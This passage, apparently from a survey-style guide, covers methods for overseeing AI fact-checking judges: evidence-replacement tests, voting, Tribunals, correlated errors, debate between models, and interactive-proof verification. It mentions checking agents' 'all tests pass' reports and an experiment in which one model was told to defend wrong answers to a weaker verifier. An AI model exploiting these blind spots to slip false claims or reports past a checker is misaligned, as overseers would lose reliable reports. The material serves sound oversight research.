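A harder test replaces the decisive passage with one that is related but inconclusive. For the drug claim, the test could replace the passage reporting the 40% cut with one on how the trial counted admissions. Qiu and colleagues ran this kind of test on 114 pairs. The judge succeeded on a pair only if it gave the right definite verdict on the original evidence and NEI on the replacement. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 54% of the pairs when prompted, 13% after fine-tuning on placeholders and 65% after fine-tuning on harder examples.

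The replacement should resemble the original in length and style. Many of Qiu's replacements were a single sentence, while the 195 hard examples averaged more than eleven sentences. On these short replacements, the DeBERTa judge trained on placeholders correctly answered NEI 90% of the time, compared with 66% for the one trained on near misses. On the longer hard examples, the judge trained on near misses did better. The short texts may have looked enough like placeholders to trigger the same shortcut, although SciBERT trained on placeholders still recognized none of them as NEI.

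The table shows how an overseer might read the results for a claim that the original evidence supports.

| Original evidence | Decisive passage removed or replaced | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | NEI | The verdict depends on the passage |
| Supported | Supported | Memory, shared wording or other evidence |
| Supported | Refuted | The judge treats silence as counter-evidence |
| NEI | NEI | The judge is too cautious or misread the passage |

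The same tests work on agents' reports about their own work. If a checker accepts "all tests pass" based on a log, the overseer can replace the final test results with output from an earlier step and run the checker again. Private logs are useful here because the checker is unlikely to have memorized them. The overseer needs a fair number of such cases. Even a checker that passed 54 out of 54 could have a true failure rate of up to 6.6%, based on the 95% interval that Qiu and colleagues calculated for their 0 out of 54.

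## Choosing the judge: larger models, repeated votes and debate

A developer whose judge makes too many mistakes can use more computation on each verdict. The simplest way is to switch to a larger model. The developer can also ask the same judge several times, add a judge from another company, or have models debate the claim before the judge decides. Fact-checking researchers have compared most of these options on claims with written evidence. Oversight researchers have concentrated on debate, because they want to know whether a weak judge can supervise a strong model.

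Extra opinions turn out to help much less than their number suggests, mainly because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

### How each procedure works

- Larger judge: a model with more parameters replaces the current judge, and nothing else changes.
- Vote: the same judge reads the claim several times, with the passages in a different order each time, and the majority verdict wins.
- Cross-family judging: models from different developers each give a verdict. The checker takes the majority, or treats disagreement as a reason to look again.
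- Opposing roles with an auditor: some models propose quotations for or against the claim, another model decides what each quotation shows, and a program works out the verdict.
- Debate: two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, which is usually weaker than they are. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it.

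### Three hundred claims, the same evidence

Pavlíček's team, which also traced search errors and judging errors, compared larger models and repeated votes, but not debate, in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, published in November 2026. They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 labelled NEI (not enough information) and 45 with conflicting evidence. Giving the same answer every time would be right for at most 35% of the claims.

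Every procedure used the same packet for a given claim, usually eight passages. The packet contained the annotators' questions and answers for that claim, mixed with items written for other claims on similar topics. No procedure could search for more passages, so the comparison isolates judging, although the annotators' answers are easier to read than real web pages.

The researchers call their arrangement of opposing roles a Tribunal. It works as follows:

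1. An advocate proposes findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation.
2. A challenger reads the same packet, but not the advocate's reply, and proposes counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
3. A program checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites.
4. An auditor reads each quotation without knowing who proposed it or what it is supposed to show, and decides what it establishes.
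5. The program keeps a finding if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and no further rule blocks it. If the remaining findings all point one way, that is the verdict. If none remain, the Tribunal abstains, which the researchers scored as NEI.

In the table, a definite verdict is any verdict other than NEI.

| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Share of those correct | Seconds per claim |
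|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 judge, 9 billion parameters (9B) | 186 | 203 | 75% | 46 |
| Qwen 3.5 judge, 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% | 123 |
| Gemma 4 judge, 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% | 59 |
| Nemotron 3.5 judge, 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% | 18 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 192 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 111 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 27B in every role | 156 | 153 | 79% | 299 |

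The smallest model was the best single judge. The larger models did worse because they were more cautious. The 27B judge answered NEI on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B judge. One claim, for example, was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque had been sentenced to eight months in jail. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had, but the 27B judge answered NEI because nothing tied the names to the event. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the 27B judge arguably followed its instructions better. The team had also developed the prompt using the 9B model, which may have given that model an advantage.

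The ranking can also change when some mistakes are worse than others. The 9B judge gave 50 wrong definite verdicts and the 27B judge gave 28. The 27B judge is the better choice if a wrong definite verdict is more than about 2.6 times as bad as an NEI verdict, which takes up a reviewer's time. Still, a developer can't assume that a larger model will be more accurate, which is consistent with the earlier comparison of ten judges.

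The vote of five gained 3.3 percentage points over the single 9B judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 6.7. It used about five times as many tokens.

### What the opposing roles added

The team tested six Tribunals, with different models in different roles, and they got between 153 and 164 claims right. The all-9B Tribunal scored below the 9B judge because it abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the judge had right. It also had almost no chance of getting the 45 conflicting claims right, since only two of the 958 definite verdicts that Tribunals issued across the whole study were "conflicting evidence".

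Some abstentions came from the program's rules. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, while three passages put it between 8.2% and 10.9%. The 9B, 27B and Gemma judges all refuted the claim, but all six Tribunals abstained. In the Tribunal the researchers describe, both proposers and the auditor agreed that the figures refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim didn't state a period.

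A better use of a Tribunal is to let it override the judge when it reaches a definite verdict and otherwise keep the judge's answer. With the 9B model in every role, this combination got 195 claims right, one fewer than the vote of five, and used slightly more tokens. The roles therefore improved accuracy about as much as asking the same question five times. The 27B judge gained more, between 6.7 and 10 points, but its best combination got only 186 right, the same number as the 9B judge alone. Each Tribunal also replaced six to eight correct verdicts with wrong ones.

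The auditor largely determined the outcome. Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, even when different models had proposed the findings. When the proposers stayed the same and the auditor changed between 9B and 27B, the outcomes matched on only 72% to 75%. Nemotron, by far the worst judge, did no visible harm as a challenger. A Tribunal is therefore much like a second judge that reads one quotation at a time. A developer with one good model should use it as the auditor.

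A Tribunal, unlike a vote, records the quotations behind each verdict, but those quotations don't guarantee that the verdict is justified. When the researchers withheld the annotators' evidence and left only the passages written for other claims, judges and Tribunals still gave definite verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Most of these verdicts matched the official label, perhaps from memory or because a leftover passage was relevant, but others were plainly baseless. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, both proposers quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation passed the program's check because it was genuine, and the auditor agreed that it refuted the claim.

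All four models in the study are small, open and compressed, and they ran with reasoning turned off. The team ran each arrangement only once, on a sample from one dataset, and many of the differences between Tribunals are too small to distinguish from chance. The strongest models of late 2026 might behave quite differently, particularly if they can reason before answering.

### Why shared errors weaken a second opinion

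Suppose two judges check the same 100 false claims, and each wrongly accepts 20. A false claim gets through only if both judges accept it. The table shows how the number that get through depends on how many errors the judges share.

| Of 100 false claims | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges accept | 4 | 15 |
| One judge accepts | 32 | 10 |
| Neither accepts | 64 | 75 |

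If the two judges' errors are independent, the second judge catches 16 of the first judge's 20 mistakes. If the errors mostly coincide, it catches five. The judges' accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer who looks only at accuracy can't tell which case applies.

Simple agreement doesn't reveal it either. Two unrelated judges that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of claims. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

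κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the judges' accuracies, and "observed" is the share of claims that both get right or both get wrong. A κ of 0 means the errors coincide only as often as they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fall on the same claims. In the example, the expected share is 0.68. Independent errors give κ = 0, while the mostly shared errors give an observed share of 0.90 and κ = 0.69.

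In the Tribunal study, κ was 0.78 between the 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge, which come from different companies, but 0.52 between the two sizes of Qwen. Using Gemma as the auditor didn't make the Tribunal's errors more independent of the 27B judge. On these claims, a smaller model from the same company was the better source of a second opinion.

Much of this overlap probably comes from both judges overusing "not enough information" (NEI) more than from shared factual errors. The verdict totals imply that about 113 of the 27B judge's 141 wrong verdicts, and about 103 of Gemma's 141, were unwarranted NEIs. A different prompt might therefore make their errors overlap less. The largest gain from overriding also came from pairing the 27B judge with the 9B auditor, which answered NEI less often.

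Repeated votes from one model are the extreme case of shared errors. A single reading by the 9B judge was right 62% of the time. If five such readings erred independently, their majority vote would be right at least 72% of the time. The actual vote was right 65% of the time, and all five readings agreed on 200 of the 300 claims.

Larger studies suggest that the problem is general. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen at random. Some of this excess is unsurprising, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and a model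 from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A developer who pays for a second judgment from another company's model may not know how much that model differs from the first.

Shared errors also distort a model's judgments of other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. This made weaker models look better than they were, because a wrong answer counted as right when the judge had made the same mistake. It made stronger models look worse, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were mistaken. An overseer should expect both errors from a judge that checks claims without consulting outside sources, and the second becomes more common as the model making the claims becomes more capable than the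 judge.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, and the researchers warn that this could undermine panels of model judges.

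These results are correlations from models that are now old, and the judges had no evidence to read. A judge given a good source can detect an error that it would have made from memory. The Tribunal paper also cites a contrary result from a courtroom-style checker whose three judges came from different model families. They disagreed on about half of the claims and made complementary errors, though the samples were small. It makes sense to measure κ on a few hundred labelled claims before paying for a second judge.

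### Disagreement as a warning

Differences between models can be useful even without a vote. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising one model's answer is to another. In their example, Llama-3-8B says that the US entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B then reads the question and answer and assigns "1942" a low probability, which flags a likely error. The score is:

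surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

The answer has T tokens (words or parts of words), and pₜ is the probability that the second model assigns to token t, given the question and the tokens before it. The second model doesn't have to generate any text, so the method takes little compute.

The score's AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, and guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average AUROC was 0.73, compared with about 0.6 for the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage comes from catching confident errors, which a model's own uncertainty can't reveal.

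The signal fails when the models share the error. When Qwen2.5-7B read trivia answers from Mistral-7B, a model of almost equal accuracy, the AUROC fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85 on the same answers. On MMLU, a model of the same size from another family worked as well as a much stronger one, but on trivia a stronger model helped, presumably because it had learned facts that the first model hadn't.

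Gorbett and Jana also tried asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct. This was close to useless, with average scores between 0.51 and 0.60. Having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers worked much better, at 0.76 to 0.90, but takes more compute. All the models had eight billion parameters or fewer, and a current model would surely do better when asked directly. Still, it seems wise to have a second judge commit to an answer before it sees the first one's. Disagreement is then a good reason for a fact-checker to search for more evidence, while agreement should add only a little confidence.

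### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. They hoped that an honest debater would usually beat a dishonest one of equal ability, because the honest debater could point out flaws in a false argument that the judge would not have found alone.

Early experiments with language models partly supported debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue over a text that the judge couldn't read, with a tool to verify their quotations. The judge answered more accurately after debate than after consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

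*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended this to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. Debate clearly helped compared with a judge answering alone only when the judge couldn't see the source article, and it did no better than letting the judge read the article.

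In another test, a consultant chose its own side, and the judge found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Rewarding a model for convincing such a judge could therefore reinforce its mistakes. When a debater faced an opponent, the judge was less likely to side with it if it had chosen the wrong answer.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the forced arguments and the hidden text. A proposer solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argues for its solution. A critic of the same strength agrees or disagrees and argues for its view. A weaker judge, who can see the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, only the proposer argues.

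The table shows how adding the critic changed macro-F1 and how often judges that reached the right verdict contributed their own reasoning instead of only summarizing the arguments.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
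| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, most of the improvement came from a 7 to 10 point drop in how often judges endorsed wrong solutions. The first Qwen result depends partly on the prompt, since a simpler prompt reduced the gain to 7.3 points.

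Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate produced no gain. The gpt-oss judge checked less when a critic was present and treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarize.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers drew it from the same five pairings that it explains. The two conditions also failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. Debate's supporters ultimately want to train models on such verdicts, which the researchers didn't do.

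### Does access to evidence explain the difference?

Studies in both literatures find little value in long arguments. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first message accounted for the whole gain from debate. In the pairings where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Choi, Zhu and Li, cited in the Tribunal paper, found that a majority vote over several models' first answers explains most of the benefit credited to discussion among them.

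The Tribunal study and Elasky's study seem to disagree about how much a critic adds. In the Tribunal study, opposing roles did no better than a vote of the same model. In three of Elasky's pairings, one critic added 14 points or more. The results differ partly because the studies used different baselines. Elasky's baseline was a judge given only one side's argument. On the programming tasks, the team also tried adding a second consultant to match the extra computation, but this didn't close the gap. They didn't test debate against a vote of several judges, the comparison in which the Tribunal showed no advantage.

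Access to evidence explains the 2024 results fairly well. Debate helps when the judge can't read the article, because the debaters bring it the passages it needs. That benefit disappears when everyone has the same passages, as in the Tribunal study.

It doesn't explain Elasky's results, because those judges could see everything. Their critic supplied work that they hadn't done but could check, such as an input that makes a program fail. When the evidence is eight short passages, a critic has much less of this work to do. Judges who read the same sentence about the bacon attack mostly differ in how much proof they require, and more argument won't resolve that difference.

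The same distinction may explain why model size matters in some studies and not in others. The Tribunal paper cites an experiment on multiple-choice questions in which no arrangement of 8B models matched a single answer from a 70B model of the same family. The models had to answer from memory, and a larger model has more knowledge to draw on. A judge that is given the evidence relies less on that knowledge.

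If this is right, debate should help fact-checking most when the critic can look for evidence that the judge lacks. The available test is discouraging but weak. In two earlier comparisons of 100 claims each, Pavlíček's team let the Tribunal search archived web pages. It made about 12 to 13 times as many model calls as a single judge but got fewer claims right (47 and 36, against 50 and 39). But one 9B model filled every role, and always answering "refuted" would have got 66 and 60 right, so the critic was too weak to be expected to help much.

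### Checks with a known error rate

In all of these procedures, the verdict depends on a model's reading of the evidence or the arguments, and nobody knows in advance how often that reading will be wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September, try to put a limit on the error. They borrow from interactive proofs, a part of theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Their verifier is a person, and the procedure is:

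1. Fix the claim, the records it refers to and the maximum number of rounds. Set the evidence value at 1.
2. Choose a check, at least partly at random, and ask the model for the details needed to carry it out.
3. If the check fails, reject the claim.
4. If it passes, multiply the evidence value by 1/q̄.
5. Accept the claim once the value reaches 1/δ. If the rounds run out first, reject it.

Here δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, and

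q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

where q is the greatest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the least chance that the verifier performs the check correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove that if these limits hold, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however cleverly the model adapts its answers.

The rule works well when each check is likely to expose an error. For example, one random test for the product of two large matrices passes a wrong product at most half the time. If the checking is error-free, five passes raise the evidence value to 32, above the 20 needed for δ = 5%.

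Random checking works badly when a single error can make a claim false. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all of its 100 requirements. If only one is broken, a random check finds it one time in 100. With a verifier who performs 90% of checks correctly, accepting the claim at the 5% level takes more than 300 passed checks, while going through the list once would take 100. The guarantee for true claims also becomes worthless, since it relies on the verifier getting all of those checks right.

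A long factual answer resembles the schedule because a single false sub-claim can go unnoticed among many true ones. An overseer could test a weaker statement, such as that fewer than a fifth of an answer's 100 sub-claims lack support. If checking were perfect, the overseer could accept that statement at the 5% level after checking 14 randomly chosen sub-claims and finding them all supported. But a single unsupported sub-claim in the sample means rejection, so an answer with only five in total would be rejected about half the time. A model could replace the person as verifier only if someone could establish a limit on its error rate that held for every strategy a claimant might use, and none of the judges described so far comes with such a limit.

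Zhang and colleagues also simulated a looser procedure without the formal checks or the threshold. One model defends its answer to a difficult multiple-choice question, and another, the verifier, accepts, rejects or challenges it. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the first answer unchanged on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

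| Defender / verifier | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Haiku's acceptance was evidence that an answer was correct on GPQA but not on HLE, where it accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. A verifier that works on moderately hard questions can thus fail completely on harder ones, where an overseer most needs help.

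The researchers then told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these answers (6%), or 18 (9%) when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes that Haiku accepted. The numbers are small, but shared errors probably explain the difference. The deliberate falsehoods covered every question, including those that Haiku could answer itself, while the honest mistakes were concentrated on questions that were hard for Sonnet and probably for Haiku too. An overseer who tests a judge only with planted falsehoods may therefore overestimate how many of the claimant's honest mistakes the judge will catch.

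## Testing the checker for shortcuts

Another weakness of testing with planted falsehoods is that people who write false claims in bulk fall into habits of wording. A judge that learns to spot these habits can score well without comparing any claim with its evidence, but it will then do much worse on claims from a different source.

In 2019, fact-checking researchers found that models trained on FEVER had learned shortcuts. Most current language models don't learn to check claims from FEVER's training data, so those shortcuts matter less now. But current models take other shortcuts, including relying on memory and deferring to authority, and much the same tests expose them.

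### How wording gave away the verdict

FEVER's annotators made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) measured how strongly negating phrases predicted the verdict. In the training data, refuted claims contained 83% of the occurrences of "did not", 88% of "failed to" and 90% of "yet to", although such claims make up less than a quarter of the dataset. The same phrases predicted the same verdict in the development set, which researchers use for testing, so a model that learned them in training would do well there too.

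To find the most useful giveaways, the researchers ranked phrases by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l|w) / p(l))

Here p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences that are phrase w in a claim with label l. The second factor compares p(l|w), how often w comes with that label, to p(l), how common the label is overall. Suppose a dataset contains a million occurrences of two-word phrases, 23% of them in refuted claims. A phrase that occurs twice, both times in refuted claims, predicts the label perfectly but has an LMI of only 0.000003. A phrase that occurs 1,200 times, 1,000 of them in refuted claims, has an LMI more than 400 times higher, and a model gains far more from learning it.

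Spotting "did not" is also much easier than working out whether a passage contradicts a claim, so a model tends to learn to spot the phrase first. It then gets most negated claims right, which leaves few errors from which it can learn to compare the claim with the passage.

Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on the claims without the evidence. This claim-only baseline got 61.7% of verdicts right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, the leading system from the 2018 FEVER competition, used the evidence and scored only about 8 points higher.

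Some of this accuracy could have come from facts BERT learned from Wikipedia during its original training. The researchers therefore trained a simpler claim-only model twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones. Most of the advantage over guessing apparently came from the claims' wording.

### A test in which each claim is both true and false

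The researchers then built a test on which wording is no help. They took a claim and its evidence from FEVER and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that reversed the facts. Crossing the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs:

| | FEVER's evidence: Telemundo is a Spanish-language network | New evidence: Telemundo is an English-language network |
|---|---|---|
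| FEVER's claim: Telemundo is an English-language network | Refuted | Supported |
| New claim: Telemundo is a Spanish-language network | Supported | Refuted |

Each claim appears once with each verdict, and so does each piece of evidence. A judge that ignores the evidence gives the same answer both times a claim appears, so it gets exactly half of the pairs right. The new evidence is false, but this doesn't matter, because the judge only has to decide what the evidence supports.

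The full symmetric test set has 956 pairs, built from 239 original pairs that NSMN had classified correctly. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended verdict 94% of the time.

BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the new pairs, and NSMN's fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) repeated the test with BERT in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, and its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.5%.

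These scores are slightly less bad than they look, because they leave out the original pair from each group of four. FEVER's own claims therefore appear only with the opposite verdict. A judge that used only the claim, and had learned the original verdict for every FEVER claim, would get one new pair in three right. BERT therefore used the evidence to some extent, though much less than its FEVER score implied.

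### Auditing a dataset with published figures

A developer can estimate how much of a score is available without reading the evidence:

share available = (claim-only accuracy − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, report that RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, scored 61.5% on FEVER from the claim alone and 88.9% with evidence. The claim alone therefore accounts for about half of the model's improvement over chance, (61.5 − 33.3) / (88.9 − 33.3). Without the NEI (not enough information) claims, the scores were 79.1% and 92.2%. If the two remaining verdicts are equally common, chance is 50% and the share rises to 69%.

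RoBERTa may have reached many of its correct verdicts by comparing the claim with the evidence, even though half of them could be reached from the wording alone. The accuracy score can't distinguish these cases. The share is only how much a judge could get right from the wording, so the symmetric test is needed to measure how much a particular judge relies on it.

Careful annotation can remove most of the problem. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) built *FEVEROUS*, a successor to FEVER with 87,026 claims that require evidence from text, tables or both. They checked for links between words and verdicts throughout annotation. They also told annotators whether the first claim from each passage should be true or false, because without this instruction people mostly wrote true ones. A claim-only model scored 58%, compared with 56% for answering "supported" every time. Accuracy can miss weaker cues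 on such an uneven dataset, because a model needs a strong cue to gain from departing from the most common answer. Still, the 2-point gap is far smaller than FEVER's 28 points.

Thorne and Vlachos report that RoBERTa scored lower on two collections of real claims when it was given the accompanying text as well as the claim. Its score fell from 46.0% to 44.8% on MultiFC and from 28.7% to 20.5% on Liar-Plus. They explain that this text isn't really evidence, so a model has little to gain from reading it. The cues in the claims themselves also differ from FEVER's, since they reflect political viewpoints rather than annotators' habits.

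A similar check is to supply the wrong evidence. In one experiment, *X-FACT* (2021), a multilingual dataset, paired each claim with random search snippets. The model did about as well as one given only the claim, as it should if the snippets are irrelevant. The real snippets, together with details such as the claim's source, added only 2.5 points.

A low claim-only score doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either, because the evidence can also reveal the verdict. Glockner and colleagues found that, on the PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence, a model that read only the claim did much worse than one that read only the search snippets.

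### Training a judge to ignore the shortcut

The simplest remedy is to give more weight to training claims that contain a giveaway phrase but don't have the label it usually signals. Schuster and colleagues did this until the phrases barely predicted the label, but BERT's score on the symmetric test set rose by only 3.3 points, to 61.6%.

Product-of-experts training worked better. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained two models together, a claim-only model B and a main model M that also read the evidence. During training they multiplied the two models' probabilities:

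combined(y) = B(y)M(y) / Σₖ B(k)M(k)

The researchers trained the main model, M, on the error of its combined prediction with B. Suppose a claim contains "did not", and B gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9 while M gives it 0.6. The combined probability is 0.54/0.58, or 0.93. If the claim is refuted, the error is 0.07, compared with 0.40 if M had been trained alone, so M learns little from this example. If the claim is supported, the error is 0.93 instead of 0.60. M therefore learns mostly from claims whose wording is misleading. After training, the researchers discarded B and used M alone.

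This raised the symmetric score from 56.5% to 66.3% without lowering accuracy on FEVER. But the judge was still wrong about a third of the time on a test built from examples that an older system had answered correctly.

The claim-only method requires knowing where the shortcut is. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) removed this requirement by replacing the claim-only model with a very small one that received the full input. Small models mostly learn easy patterns, so their confident mistakes can reveal a dataset's shortcuts. Sanh and colleagues tested this on natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Of 1,000 confident mistakes by the small model, 43% involved a negation that it treated as a contradiction, and another 43% involved shared words that it treated as agreement.

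Training against the small model raised BERT's accuracy from 27% to 56% on sentence pairs that shared many words but didn't agree. But accuracy fell from 98% to 81% on similar pairs that did agree. A developer who looked only at the first result wouldn't have noticed that BERT now labeled more agreeing pairs as not agreeing.

A developer can also continue training on symmetric pairs. Thorne and Vlachos did this with about 700 examples. BERT's symmetric score rose by 12 points, but its FEVER score fell by 8, partly because the new examples had no NEI claims. They recovered some of the loss by penalizing changes to the parameters that mattered most for the original task, a technique called elastic weight consolidation.

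The most ambitious remedy was a new dataset, VitaminC, which Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built from Wikipedia's edit history in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. For each of these, they wrote, where possible, one claim that only the old sentence supported and one that only the new sentence supported. For example, one edit raised the sales figure for the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 to 5.264 million, and the two claims were that sales were below 5 million and that they were above 5 million. The annotators avoided copying exact figures so that checkers couldn't use shared words as a new shortcut. They also wrote 163,180 further pairs by altering FEVER's evidence.

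The researchers then tested whether judges changed their verdict when the evidence changed. ALBERT, another relative of BERT, did so on 56% of claims after training on FEVER and on 86% after training on FEVER and VitaminC. For a larger version, the figures were 65% and 91%.

The table compares the remedies. The starting scores differ because the studies used different models and versions of the tests, so only the change within each row is informative.

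| Remedy | Model | Symmetric accuracy | FEVER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-weighting training claims | BERT | 58.3 → 61.6 | 86.2 → 84.6 |
| Product of experts | BERT | 56.5 → 66.3 | 86.0 → 86.5 |
| Further training on symmetric pairs | BERT | 74.8 → 87.1 | 86.9 → 78.8 |
| The same, protecting important parameters | BERT | 74.8 → 85.1 | 86.9 → 82.2 |
| Adding VitaminC | ALBERT | 81.2 → 91.6 | 95.1 → 94.2 |

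Training on contrasting examples seems to work better than discouraging reliance on a cue. But the comparison favors the last three rows, because their training data included pairs made the same way as the test pairs. The larger ALBERT, trained only on FEVER, scored 87.1% on the symmetric test, so a better model also relies less on the shortcut.

### When the judge answers from memory

When a current language model receives a claim and a passage in a prompt, its extensive background knowledge can override the passage. There is no particular reason to expect the model to associate "did not" with "refuted".

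Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then swapped the reference. For a question about goalkeepers, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, or with a random person who wasn't a footballer. The judge should then accept answers that match the new name and reject Buffon. Half of the candidates matched the new reference, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy on science questions with random replacements, where the judges had the most trouble.

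| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Llama did worse than guessing because it often rejected answers that matched the reference it was given. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement reference agreed with a judge's own answer, so the judges were able to do the task.

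Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference cut its loss from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66 points, but helped when the replacement was plausible. GPT-5's small loss suggests that this version of the problem is largely solved in newer models.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested a harder version of this problem by telling models to answer questions using only a given passage. GPT-5.2 still scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its beliefs in an implausible way than when it agreed with them. Matching two short answers is probably easier than drawing an answer from a passage, which could explain why GPT-5 did so much better in the other experiment.

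A passage can also interfere with a model's use of its own knowledge. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and rely on what it knew, but its accuracy still fell from 89% to 34% when the passage contained a plausible contradiction. A judge can therefore rely too much on its memory for some claims and too much on a bad source for others.

An overseer won't always want a judge to follow the passage. In one case, the passage recommended treating a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer to whether a toothache is treatable at home was simply "yes", and the model's answer agreed. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. It was right about the advice, but its verdict no longer showed whether the answer matched the reference. A better design would have the judge report separately what the evidence supports and whether there is reason to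 distrust that evidence.

### Length, tone and authority

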